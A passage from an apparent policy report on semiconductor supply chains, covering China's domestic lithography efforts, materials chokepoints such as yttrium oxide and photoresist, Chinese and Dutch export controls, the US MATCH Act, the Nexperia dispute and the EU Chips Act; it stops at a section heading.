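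Many of the engineers who service ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are Chinese, and ChinaTalk expects them to stay and work for the factories. Getting parts would be a bigger problem. Beijing RSLaser might supply some light sources, and unauthorised dealers sell other components, but it is unclear how much of the demand they would meet.

China also has plenty of machines to take parts from. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that about 350 immersion scanners operate there. SMIC's advanced lines probably need only a small fraction of them. If each wafer needs 60 immersion exposures, and a machine handles 240 wafers an hour and runs 70% of the time, about 22 machines could process 45,000 wafers a month, SMIC's estimated advanced capacity at the end of 2025. SMIC could keep those lines running long after the rest of the fleet had declined, provided that parts from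 other models fit.

@lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, argues that the servicing ban proposed in the MATCH Act would help China build its own scanners, because Chinese companies could take the abandoned machines apart and use operating data that even the factories cannot see now. A ban would make this more tempting, since a machine that its maker no longer services is worth more as a source of parts and knowledge. But Reuters reports that about 100 recent graduates in China are already taking apart and reassembling components from DUV and EUV machines. Knowing how a lens is shaped also does not enable a company to make one.

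### Where Chinese machines already sell

Chinese chip factories bought 35% of their equipment from Chinese suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Naura, in Beijing, makes deposition and etching machines. Its revenue was 27.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 6.1 billion in all of 2020. AMEC, in Shanghai, is best known for its etching machines.

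| Machine type | Main foreign makers | Chinese makers | Chinese share of purchases in China, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, ASM International | Naura, AMEC | Over 40% |
| Etching | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% |
| Inspection and measurement | KLA | SiCarrier and smaller firms | 25% |
| Lithography, all types | ASML, Nikon, Canon | SMEE, Aishengna | 18% |
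| Immersion DUV only | ASML, Nikon | Aishengna | First machines under test |
| EUV only | ASML | None | None |

These shares cover machines for both the newest chips and very old ones. The 18% for lithography comes mostly from equipment for older chips and for packaging, and China does not produce equivalents of ASML's immersion scanners or EUV machines in volume. China also still depends more on foreign suppliers for inspection machines than for etching machines.

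According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require, although they may process fewer wafers an hour. The memory maker YMTC used to buy roughly half its equipment from American suppliers. TrendForce reports that YMTC is now moving towards factories with mostly Chinese machines.

SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with close links to Huawei, showed about 30 machines at a trade fair in March 2025, including etching, deposition and inspection equipment. The range was impressive for a firm founded in 2021, but displaying the machines is not evidence that they work well in a factory. Chinese equipment makers will get more opportunities to prove their machines in production, because since the end of 2025 the government has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers.

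### China's first immersion scanners

A prototype shows that a design can work. A qualified tool has passed a chip factory's own tests, including tests of speed, accuracy and reliability on thousands of wafers. "Volume production" can mean either that a company builds many machines or that factories use them to make many chips, and news reports are often unclear about which is meant.

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to make DUV machines since 2002, but has had the most success with machines for chip packaging. It announced an immersion scanner for 28 nm chips in 2023, but no factory is known to have used it in production. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a less advanced DUV scanner with an overlay error (the misalignment between layers) of 15 nm. The figure for ASML's best immersion machines is 2.5 nm, according to Tom's Hardware. An error of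 15 nm would be almost as wide as a line in SMIC's N+3 process.

SMIC began testing a more advanced machine in 2025, an immersion scanner from SiCarrier's subsidiary Yuliangsheng. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, has since absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that Aishengna began "mass producing" immersion machines in 2026 and planned to make about five that year and 20 in 2027.

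"Mass producing" overstates an output of five machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) describes the first five as delivered and undergoing tests in chip factories, so they were not yet qualified tools. Aishengna has published no figures for their speed or accuracy. Many critical components still come from Japan, so a foreign government could interrupt production. Tom's Hardware blames the low output on delays in Japan.

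China imported 95 DUV machines in 2025, according to TrendForce, so Aishengna's 20 a year would meet only part of its demand. They could still matter a great deal for AI chips. Twenty machines with the speed and accuracy assumed above for ASML's could handle nearly all the immersion exposures for SMIC's advanced lines. But Aishengna's design is reportedly comparable to a scanner that ASML introduced more than 15 years ago, so SMIC would need many more than 20.

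### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government project had completed an EUV prototype in Shenzhen early that year. Huawei coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Former ASML engineers, some working under false names, reverse-engineered the technology. The team used parts from older ASML machines and restricted components from Nikon and Canon. The prototype fills almost an entire factory floor, while ASML's machines are about the size of a school bus. At the time of the report, it could produce EUV light but had not made a working chip.

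The machine's biggest weakness is its optics. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics got EUV light into the optical system, but Reuters' sources said the optics still needed considerable improvement.

China's EUV light sources also fall short of commercial ones. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Lin Nan, who used to work on light sources at ASML, has built a system that turns 3.42% of the laser's energy into useful EUV light. A commercial machine needs about 5.5%. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology uses an electrical discharge as well as a laser and has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 for ASML's production machines. At that power, each exposure would take about six times as long with the same mirrors and photoresist.

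The government wants the prototype to produce working chips by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. Meeting either date would be a major achievement, but making a few working chips would not mean the machine was ready for mass production. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, and its customers didn't begin selling chips made with EUV until 2019.

### When China might have machines for volume production

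Forecasts differ partly because they describe different milestones:

| Forecast | Made in | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| People close to the Shenzhen project, in Reuters | December 2025 | – | Working chips from the prototype around 2030 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, in AI Futures Project | March 2026 | Fully Chinese machines by 2030 | Pre-commercial machines by 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use at 7 nm in 2032–2038 | Large-scale commercial use at 5 nm in 2037–2044 |
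| The bank UBS, in TrendForce | September 2026 | High-volume production in 2028–2031 | Unlikely before 2036 |

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on ASML's history. It judges Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be roughly equal to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML took another eight years to build a scanner good enough for 7 nm chips, and TSMC began commercial production at 7 nm three years later. At the same pace, China would have such a scanner in 2033 and begin commercial production in 2036. Counting instead from when each industry began work on DUV gives 2032 to 2038. The project stresses that these dates are starting points for a forecast, and one company's history is not enough to tell how fast a follower might go.

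China has some advantages that ASML lacked. It knows that tin worked, so it need not repeat ASML's experiments with xenon. The state can fund development for years without expecting a profit, and AI can help with the machines' software and with simulations that replace some physical experiments. But China's suppliers have less experience than Zeiss or Trumpf, and its chipmakers have little commercial reason to struggle with a domestic scanner while they can still buy a better one from ASML.

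Aishengna's deliveries are consistent with the later dates. The AI Futures Project had already allowed for mass production in 2027 of a Chinese machine similar to ASML's from about 2009, and for several more years before chipmakers could use domestic machines to make 7 nm chips on a large scale.

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in November 2026 that the lack of EUV left China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind, and *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports an estimate of 15 years from the head of Zeiss. Both estimates describe the present gap, which could take more or less time to close. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the question. Fouquet, for example, argues that selling China older machines is safer than pushing it to develop its own. Repeat orders for Aishengna's scanners from SMIC or the memory maker CXMT, after a year of use, would be better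 evidence of China's progress than either estimate.

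## Materials and minerals

Chip factories need wafers, gases and hundreds of chemicals as well as machines. Japanese and European companies make many of the purest of these materials, and China refines most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths. Since 2023 China has used export licences to control who gets these metals. Yttrium oxide, which protects the inside of etching machines, now costs about 125 times as much in Europe as in China.

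### Deposits, refineries and qualified chemicals

Few chip materials depend on a rare deposit. The best-known exception is the very pure quartz around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Wafer makers melt silicon in quartz crucibles, and Spruce Pine supplies most of the quartz pure enough to line them. Floods closed its mines for a few weeks in 2024, but wafer makers had enough stock to carry on. A rival would have to find a similar deposit or purify ordinary quartz at much higher cost.

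Limited refining capacity is a more common problem. Many countries have bauxite, the ore of aluminium, but it contains so little gallium that companies extract gallium only as a by-product of aluminium refining. Germanium comes mostly from zinc smelters and coal ash.

Rare earths are hard to refine because they occur together and are chemically very similar. A separation plant dissolves them in acid, adds an oily solvent that takes up one metal slightly more readily than its neighbour, and repeats the extraction many times. If each step improves the ratio of two metals by a factor of 1.5, even an ideal plant needs 29 steps to turn an equal mix into a ratio of 100,000 to one, and the ore contains more than a dozen such metals. The consultancy CRU estimates that China has about 99% of the world's capacity for separating heavy rare earths, the group that includes yttrium, dysprosium and terbium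 (cited in 王, 2026, *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*). China also processes ore from Myanmar.

A chemical that several companies make can still be hard to replace once a factory has qualified one supplier's version. Ordinary sulphuric acid is cheap, but a chip factory may allow only a few parts per trillion of some metals, or a few grams per million tonnes, in the acid it uses to clean wafers.

Photoresist is harder to replace than acid. A factory adjusts its exposure, baking and etching to one resist's recipe, and corrects the shapes on its masks for how that resist responds to light. A different resist needs new settings and sometimes new masks. Since a wafer spends about three months in an advanced factory, three full rounds of testing can take nine months.

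Photoresist accounts for little of a chip's cost, but a bad batch can ruin thousands of wafers. One contaminated batch cost TSMC about $550 million in revenue in early 2019. Factories therefore have little reason to switch to a slightly cheaper supplier.

### Who supplies the factories

| Material | Japanese suppliers | European suppliers | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polysilicon, the raw material for wafers | Tokuyama | Wacker, about half | Hemlock (US) |
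| Wafers | Shin-Etsu and Sumco, about half together | Siltronic, roughly an eighth | GlobalWafers (Taiwan), SK Siltron (South Korea) |
| Silicon-on-insulator wafers | Shin-Etsu | Soitec, about 70% | GlobalWafers |
| Advanced photoresists | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm and Sumitomo Chemical, about 90% together | – | DuPont's former electronics business (US), Dongjin Semichem (South Korea) |
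| Blank plates for EUV masks | Hoya and AGC, nearly all | – | – |
| Industrial gases, for all industries | Nippon Sanso | Air Liquide and Linde, about half together | Air Products (US) |
| Cleaning and polishing chemicals | Kanto Chemical, Fujifilm | BASF, Merck | Entegris (US), Soulbrain (South Korea) |

The shares are approximate. Japan's position is strongest in photoresists and mask blanks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel make most of their own masks for leading chips, but they use Japanese blanks. JSR has belonged to a Japanese state-backed fund since 2024.

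Europe is strong in polysilicon and gases. Wacker, a German company, says that about half the world's chips start from its silicon. Siltronic, another German company, gives chipmakers an alternative to Japanese wafer suppliers such as Shin-Etsu, but chipmakers could replace Siltronic more easily than Shin-Etsu. Soitec, in France, has a far larger share of its market than Siltronic, but that market is small. It makes wafers with an insulating layer just below the surface, which suit radio chips in phones and optical links in data centres. AI logic dies use ordinary wafers, so Soitec gives France little influence over their production.

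Air Liquide, a French company, and Linde often build a plant beside a chip factory and deliver nitrogen by pipe. The country that hosts the factory therefore has authority over the plant. Linde has German roots, but it is incorporated in Ireland, has its head office in Britain and lists its shares only in New York. The German company Merck had electronics sales of about €3.8 billion in 2024, including compounds that deposition machines use to build films. BASF, also German, is building a plant for chip-grade sulphuric acid in Ludwigshafen. Merck and BASF have competitors for most of their products, so a European export ban would do the most harm during the months factories needed to qualify substitutes.

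Japan restricted exports of three materials to South Korea in July 2019, including EUV photoresist and hydrogen fluoride, a chemical for etching and cleaning. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell by more than 80% between 2018 and 2020, as Korean companies supplied more of it. Chipmakers found photoresist harder to replace and kept buying it from Japanese companies, reportedly in part through a JSR joint venture in Belgium. Samsung and SK Hynix never had to stop production, and Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023.

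### Where China's metals enter chips and machines

China produces nearly all the world's newly refined gallium and more than half of its germanium, but neither is a main ingredient of an AI logic die. Manufacturers use gallium nitride in chips that convert voltages in server power supplies, and gallium arsenide in some lasers for optical links. Foundries add small amounts of silicon-germanium to transistors to help current flow, but much more germanium goes into optical fibre and infrared lenses.

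Rare earths matter more for chipmaking machines than for the chips themselves. Strong magnets containing neodymium help move the wafer inside a lithography machine, and a little dysprosium or terbium keeps these magnets working when they get hot. Etching machines need yttrium for a coating of yttrium oxide, which slows the damage that plasma does to the machine's parts. Particles from damaged parts can fall on the wafer.

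### China's export controls

China began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after BIS announced new chip controls, China banned exports of both metals to the United States, along with antimony and superhard materials. The announcement, reproduced in 广西新闻网's *商务部：《关于加强相关两用物项对美国出口管制的公告》部分暂停实施* (2026), also threatened legal action against anyone in another country who passed these Chinese goods on to American buyers. In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, including yttrium, dysprosium and terbium, to any country.

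The rules of 9 October 2025 went much further. For the first time, China required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for shipments between two other countries, according to the law firm White & Case in *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. The rules covered Chinese rare earths, foreign products made with Chinese rare-earth technology, and certain foreign-made products, such as magnets, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value (ten cents in a $100 magnet). China would have reviewed licence applications case by case if they involved chips of 14 nm or below, or machines for making them.

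Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) compares these rules with the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, but the usual US de minimis threshold is 25%. China would have had trouble finding out what foreign companies put in their products. It would have had to enforce the rules mainly by refusing future supplies to companies it caught breaking them.

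The rules on foreign-made products were due to start on 1 December 2025, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs. China suspended them in November, after the Busan truce, so they have never applied. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. The ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States is suspended separately, until 27 January. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Voice of America that ordinary licensing and the ban on sales to US military users both remain (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, republished by Alaska Native News, 2026).

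In early December 2026, the position was as follows:

| Chinese control | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to US military users | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including yttrium | April 2025 | In force |
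| Licences for five more rare earths, and rules for foreign-made products | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

China's truce with the United States did not help Japan. China objected to remarks about Taiwan by the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, and tightened its export controls. In February 2026 it listed 20 Japanese entities to which Chinese companies may not export any dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, according to the law firm Han Kun (2026).

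### Prices, shipments and production

王 reports that China's exports of yttrium oxide to Japan fell from 887 tonnes in the first nine months of 2025 to 18 tonnes in the same period of 2026. Japan bought more from South Korea and the United States, but its total imports still fell by about 70%, to 294 tonnes. In September it paid 64 times as much per tonne as a year earlier. Japan's dysprosium imports also fell, to 13 tonnes in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026).

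The truce did not restore normal trade with the United States either. China shipped about 60 tonnes of yttrium oxide there in March 2026, nothing in May or June, and some again in July. Some Chinese suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence, because they fear the buyer will pass the goods to a restricted user.

In November 2026 a tonne of yttrium oxide cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China. Dysprosium was about 20 times as expensive outside China as inside, gallium 12 times and terbium 8 times. These price gaps can last because China's export controls prevent traders from buying in China and selling abroad.

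The danger to chipmaking is that manufacturers cannot get yttrium oxide at any price. Two North American coating companies said in February that they had paused part of their production, and one turned away small and foreign customers to save its stock for larger ones. High prices alone would do little harm. If an etching machine needed two kilograms of the oxide (an illustrative amount), the European price would add about $2,300 to the cost of a machine that might sell for $5 million.

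Chip factories seem to have avoided disruption so far. The *Financial Times* reported in October that Japan could run short of yttrium within months, which Japan's industry minister denied. Kioxia, a Japanese memory chip maker, said in November that its production had not been affected. Large customers often hold stocks, and the material passes through several companies between the refinery and the chip factory, so any disruption would reach the factories late.

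### Yttrium oxide and immersion photoresist

Yttrium oxide meets all three conditions for a chokepoint: few suppliers, no quick substitute and a government able to stop exports. If 99% of supply is withheld, the price formula of Clayton and colleagues gives a 2.5-fold increase when substitution is easy (*σ* = 6) and a 100-fold increase when it is hard (*σ* = 2). The observed 125-fold price gap is much closer to the second figure, but the match may be partly luck because the formula describes an effective price after buyers have adjusted.

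Companies are developing new sources of yttrium outside China. The Australian company Lynas plans to produce it in Malaysia by 2028, and the Belgian chemical company Solvay expects the first raw material from Brazil for its French plant that year. USA Rare Earth delivered a first batch from a demonstration plant in Colorado in November 2026. If these projects succeed, China's hold on yttrium could weaken considerably within two or three years.

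Until then, China can restrict yttrium and lose very little revenue. At the current Chinese price, the 887 tonnes that Japan bought in nine months of 2025 would sell for only $8 million. The American ban on design software put far more revenue at risk.

China's own chip factories are also affected. Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese materials company, planned to buy yttrium in China, turn it into coating material in Japan and sell that back to China, but said in August that it had none to spare for export. Chinese coating suppliers may take over these orders, but according to 虎嗅网's *比中国贵125倍，欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇* (2026), they must first pass their customers' certification.

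Immersion photoresist is a possible chokepoint against China. SMIC needs a lot of it, because every extra exposure in multipatterning requires a fresh coat. Japanese companies dominate the supply, and Chinese companies make only a small part of what China uses. Stockpiling helps less than it does with metals, since photoresist usually keeps for only six to twelve months. If SMIC had nine months' supply and needed 18 months to qualify a Chinese resist, it would have a nine-month shortage.

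Japan has legal authority over these exports and used it to restrict sales to South Korea in 2019. But if it banned exports to China, Japanese companies would lose a large market, and China could respond by stopping the remaining yttrium shipments, which would make it harder for Tokyo Electron and its suppliers to build etching machines. Japan could probably damage China's advanced chip production more by withholding photoresist than China could damage Japan's by withholding yttrium, but China can apply pressure with much less harm to itself.

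### The draft controls on AI technologies

China also restricts exports of know-how. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), companies would need licences to export technology for designing AI chips with dies stacked or placed side by side on an interposer. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of AI models trained on sensitive national data.

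The catalogue rests on China's Foreign Trade Law and the mineral controls mainly on its Export Control Law, but both let the government require a licence or refuse a transfer. The draft is narrower than the October 2025 mineral rules because it does not cover products made with the listed technologies. In answers reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the commerce ministry says that installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export, but offering it to foreign customers through an app or a programming interface would not. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Chinese designers who have their chips made abroad could get automatic licences, but they would still need a foreign foundry that US rules allow to accept the order.

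Public comment closed on 15 November, and the licensing rules were still a draft in early December. China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), announced with the draft that companies must already register exports of the listed technologies. They must also register when a foreign owner takes control of the technology, so Beijing should learn of some takeovers of Chinese AI companies in advance.

China's AI controls would probably withhold little that foreign chip designers need, since Nvidia and TSMC are ahead of Chinese companies in joining and stacking dies. China's export control catalogue has more effect on technologies in which China leads. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that China added gallium extraction to the catalogue in July 2025. Companies that want to build gallium plants outside China may therefore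 have to develop the process without Chinese help.

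## Who decides over Europe's suppliers

A country holds a chokepoint if the supplier is on its territory, and commands it only if its own government decides who gets the goods. The Netherlands holds a chokepoint in lithography through ASML but has limited command of it. Dutch ministers sign the export licences, but most of their big decisions on China since 2019 have followed an American request or rule.

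The European Union has less say than its member states. It keeps a common list of goods that need an export licence because they have both civilian and military uses. National governments grant or refuse the licences and can add their own items for reasons of public security. The Dutch rules for DUV machines began as such additions.

### Dutch licences since 2018

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, reportedly SMIC. American officials first looked for a way to stop the sale themselves. According to a January 2020 Reuters report, the Commerce Department checked whether American parts made up more than 25% of the machine's value, the usual de minimis threshold, and found that they did not. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo then pressed the Dutch government to block the sale in June 2019, and White House officials showed Prime Minister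 Mark Rutte classified intelligence in July. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, which had expired at the end of June.

The Dutch government could block exports of EUV machines without a new rule because they were already on the common export control list, but it had to write one for DUV machines.

| Date | Dutch decision | What the United States had done |
|---|---|---|
| June–July 2019 | Does not renew the EUV licence | Asked the Dutch to stop the sale |
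| September 2023 | Requires licences for newer immersion scanners, from the NXT:2000i on | Restricted its own machines in October 2022, then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow |
| Late 2023 | Withdraws part of a licence for immersion scanners | Reportedly asked ASML to cancel some shipments early |
| September 2024 | Requires licences for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Claimed jurisdiction over the same models in October 2023 |
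| April 2025 | Adds some measuring and inspection equipment | Already controlled similar equipment |

BIS had claimed authority over the two older models if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory, so ASML had to apply to Washington for a licence. In 2024 the Dutch government regained the power to decide by adopting a licence requirement much like the American one, and ASML could apply in The Hague again.

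The Dutch government acts partly on its own judgment. Its intelligence services have long warned about Chinese theft of technology, and it might have restricted some of these machines anyway. It also left gaps that Washington dislikes. ASML can still sell immersion scanners to Chinese factories that make older chips, and it can still service machines in advanced factories.

### What the MATCH Act would require

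Congress is trying to close those gaps with the MATCH Act. Its first version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would give BIS and the State Department 60 days to list every type of chipmaking equipment that China does not produce in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Some machines would be on the list from the start, regardless of performance. These include all immersion DUV scanners, and the etching and deposition machines used to make the vertical connections through a die that high-bandwidth memory needs.

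The bill requires a ban on sales of listed equipment to all of China, except to existing factories that foreign companies own there, such as Samsung's. A second set of rules covers nearly everything that certain Chinese facilities might buy. It applies to all factories that make advanced chips, and to any facility belonging to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, the foundry Hua Hong or a Chinese maker of chip equipment. The rules also cover these companies' joint ventures and research partners.

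Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. The administration could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if it certified that an ally was taking concrete steps. After that, BIS would have to impose American controls on the ally's exports. It could do so in two ways:

- It could claim jurisdiction over the machines themselves. The de minimis threshold would fall to zero, and a single chip made with American equipment would be enough. A Dutch etching machine with 12% American content, which today needs no US licence even for a factory with footnote 5, would then need one.
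- It could forbid the use of essential American components in machines bound for China. For ASML, the obvious target is the light source from its subsidiary Cymer in San Diego.

The second method is harder to resist. A Dutch court could rule that American law does not bind ASML in the Netherlands, but it could not force the export of light sources from California.

Servicing machines in the named factories would require a licence, which BIS would have to refuse. The definition of servicing covers repairs, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and sharing good maintenance practice. An ally that adopted all the controls could get its own authority back, but if it later weakened them, BIS would have to reimpose the American ones. The Netherlands could therefore not use its ASML licences to bargain with Beijing.

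The bill as introduced would expire after five years, so ChinaTalk overstates when it says the bill puts the controls permanently out of the reach of future presidents.

Two weeks after the bill appeared, its sponsor, Republican congressman Michael Baumgartner, offered a narrower version. Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) attributes the change to objections from allies and American technology companies.

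| | Introduced on 2 April 2026 | Narrower version, mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV scanners | Banned for all of China | Banned for all of China |
| Cryogenic etching machines | Banned for all of China | No countrywide ban |
| Chinese chipmakers named | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, at sites already barred from using American tools |
| Servicing | Licence required, always refused | Licence required, no automatic refusal |

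### The bill in Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the narrower version on 22 April by 36 votes to 8, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In the summer, supporters began trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, together with two measures on AI chip exports. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so a controversial measure is much more likely to pass as part of one than alone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's reaction in July.

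The outcome was uncertain until the last moment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the three measures, giving the sponsors the last approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But on 8 December, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (IO+, 2026) reported that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego still thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait.

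Later that day, a senior House Republican released a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages that included the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. Chris McGuire, a White House official under Joe Biden, told them that the text was softer than the original. He said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can now buy. The bill still had to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. If it becomes law at the end of December with the 150 days intact, the allies' deadline will fall at the end of May 2027, or in late August if the final text also keeps the extension.

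### The sponsors, the Dutch government and ASML

In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast says that without these tools "China can't make their own chips". Baumgartner wants America and its allies to "move in lockstep". Supporters also argue that the current rules are unfair to American toolmakers, which may not service machines in China's advanced factories, while ASML and Tokyo Electron may. ChinaTalk estimates that such work in China brings in up to 25% of a company's income. For ASML this must be too high, because service and upgrades worldwide made up about 25% of its sales in 2025.

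Mast's claim is also overstated. A ban on new machines would limit how fast Chinese chipmakers could add capacity, which matters a good deal for AI chips, but existing lines would keep running. Those lines are vulnerable mainly to a loss of service and spare parts, and the sponsors made their biggest concessions on these in April.

The Dutch government objects mostly to the United States making the decision. A foreign ministry spokesperson told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures are "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its business in China (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). His warning fits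 the bill as introduced in April better than the narrower version, whose countrywide lithography ban covers immersion scanners but would still let ASML sell simpler DUV machines to many Chinese factories.

Sjoerdsma has lobbied in person. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) describes a June visit to Washington as the second by Dutch ministers in a short time, and he planned more talks there on 9 and 10 December. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has sided with the Dutch, saying allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation.

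ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limiting sales would make Chinese competitors develop their own machines faster. He has an interest in saying so, but a ban would give Chinese chipmakers a stronger reason to put up with a poor domestic scanner. It is less clear how much stronger, because the Chinese government is already pushing them to buy domestic machines.

| ASML and China | Amount |
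|---|---|
| Share of revenue in 2025 | Nearly a third, or about €10 billion |
| Expected share of sales in 2026 | About 20% |
| Sales that the bill puts at risk | Up to $9 billion |

The last figure comes from IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) and is probably close to the whole of ASML's Chinese business. Losing that business would hurt ASML but not endanger it. The company made a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and demand for AI chips is raising its sales elsewhere.

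European governments have defied American sanctions before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan lifted the sanctions within months. ChinaTalk doubts that this would happen again, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy supply, while the MATCH Act threatens the sales of particular firms. ASML is also in a weaker position than the pipeline builders were, because whoever its customers are, it has to keep buying and developing its light sources in the United States.

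### Nexperia and the power of cheap chips

Nexperia is a harder case for Europe than ASML, because here China had the chokepoint. The company, based in Nijmegen, makes diodes, transistors and simple logic chips, many of which cost a few cents. It makes most of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester, and in 2025 it sent about 70% of its output to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging.

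BIS put Nexperia's Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024, and its planned Affiliates Rule would extend the restrictions to Nexperia. In June 2025, American officials told the Dutch that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, to get an exemption, according to documents that an Amsterdam court later published. On 30 September, a day after BIS announced the rule, the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, took control of major decisions at Nexperia under a 1952 law meant for shortages of essential goods. He said that Zhang was moving technology and money out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure. He may have acted for both reasons. The court had its own evidence of mismanagement when it suspended Zhang a week later.

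China barred exports from Dongguan on 4 October. Within weeks Honda stopped a factory in Mexico, Volkswagen warned of stoppages, and the German supplier Bosch cut working hours at one plant. Other companies make similar parts, but a carmaker has to test and approve a replacement, which can take months. Many carmakers had few of the parts in stock because nobody had considered a five-cent diode strategically important.

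Cutting off diodes does damage faster than cutting off lithography machines. If the Dutch stop selling scanners, Chinese factories can keep using the ones they have, and the loss builds up over years, while a car factory that can't buy diodes stops when its stock runs out. In a confrontation that lasts only a few months, control over the packaging plant in Dongguan therefore gives more leverage than control over ASML's machines, even though the machines are far harder to replace.

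The United States and China also had a part in settling the dispute. After Trump and Xi met in Busan, the White House announced on 1 November that Nexperia's shipments from China would resume. Beijing began exempting chips for civilian use, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November.

The company stayed divided. The Dutch headquarters in Nijmegen had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in late October, saying the Chinese unit would not pay for them. The Chinese unit refused to take orders from headquarters and looked for wafers in China. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a full investigation and kept Zhang suspended.

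### The Chips Act and its revision

The European Chips Act of 2023 is the EU's main attempt to produce more chips at home. It aims to raise €43 billion in public and private investment and to double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030. The European Court of Auditors reported in 2025 that the Commission forecast a share of only 11.7%. In July 2025, Intel gave up its plan to build the largest new factory, in Magdeburg.

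TSMC's joint venture in Dresden is going ahead with €5 billion of German aid and should begin production in 2027. Its 12 to 28 nm processes suit car and industrial chips, but not leading AI chips. The plant would not have replaced Nexperia's diodes either, which depend far more on cheap packaging than on advanced lithography.

The act also lets the member states' governments declare a supply crisis by voting in the Council on a proposal from the Commission. The Commission can then demand information from companies and require subsidised factories to fill urgent orders first. That requirement applies only to factories in Europe, so it would not have helped in Dongguan.

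In September 2025, all 27 EU member states called for a revised Chips Act, known as Chips Act 2.0. However much money it provides for new fabs, a stockpile would be the cheapest protection against another supply disruption like Nexperia's. The company's annual sales are about $2 billion, so three months' worth of everything it makes would cost around $500 million, just over 1% of the investment planned in the original act. Simple chips can be stored for years. A second packaging plant outside China would take longer to set up but provide more lasting protection, and carmakers would have to accept slightly more expensive parts.

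### The anti-coercion instrument

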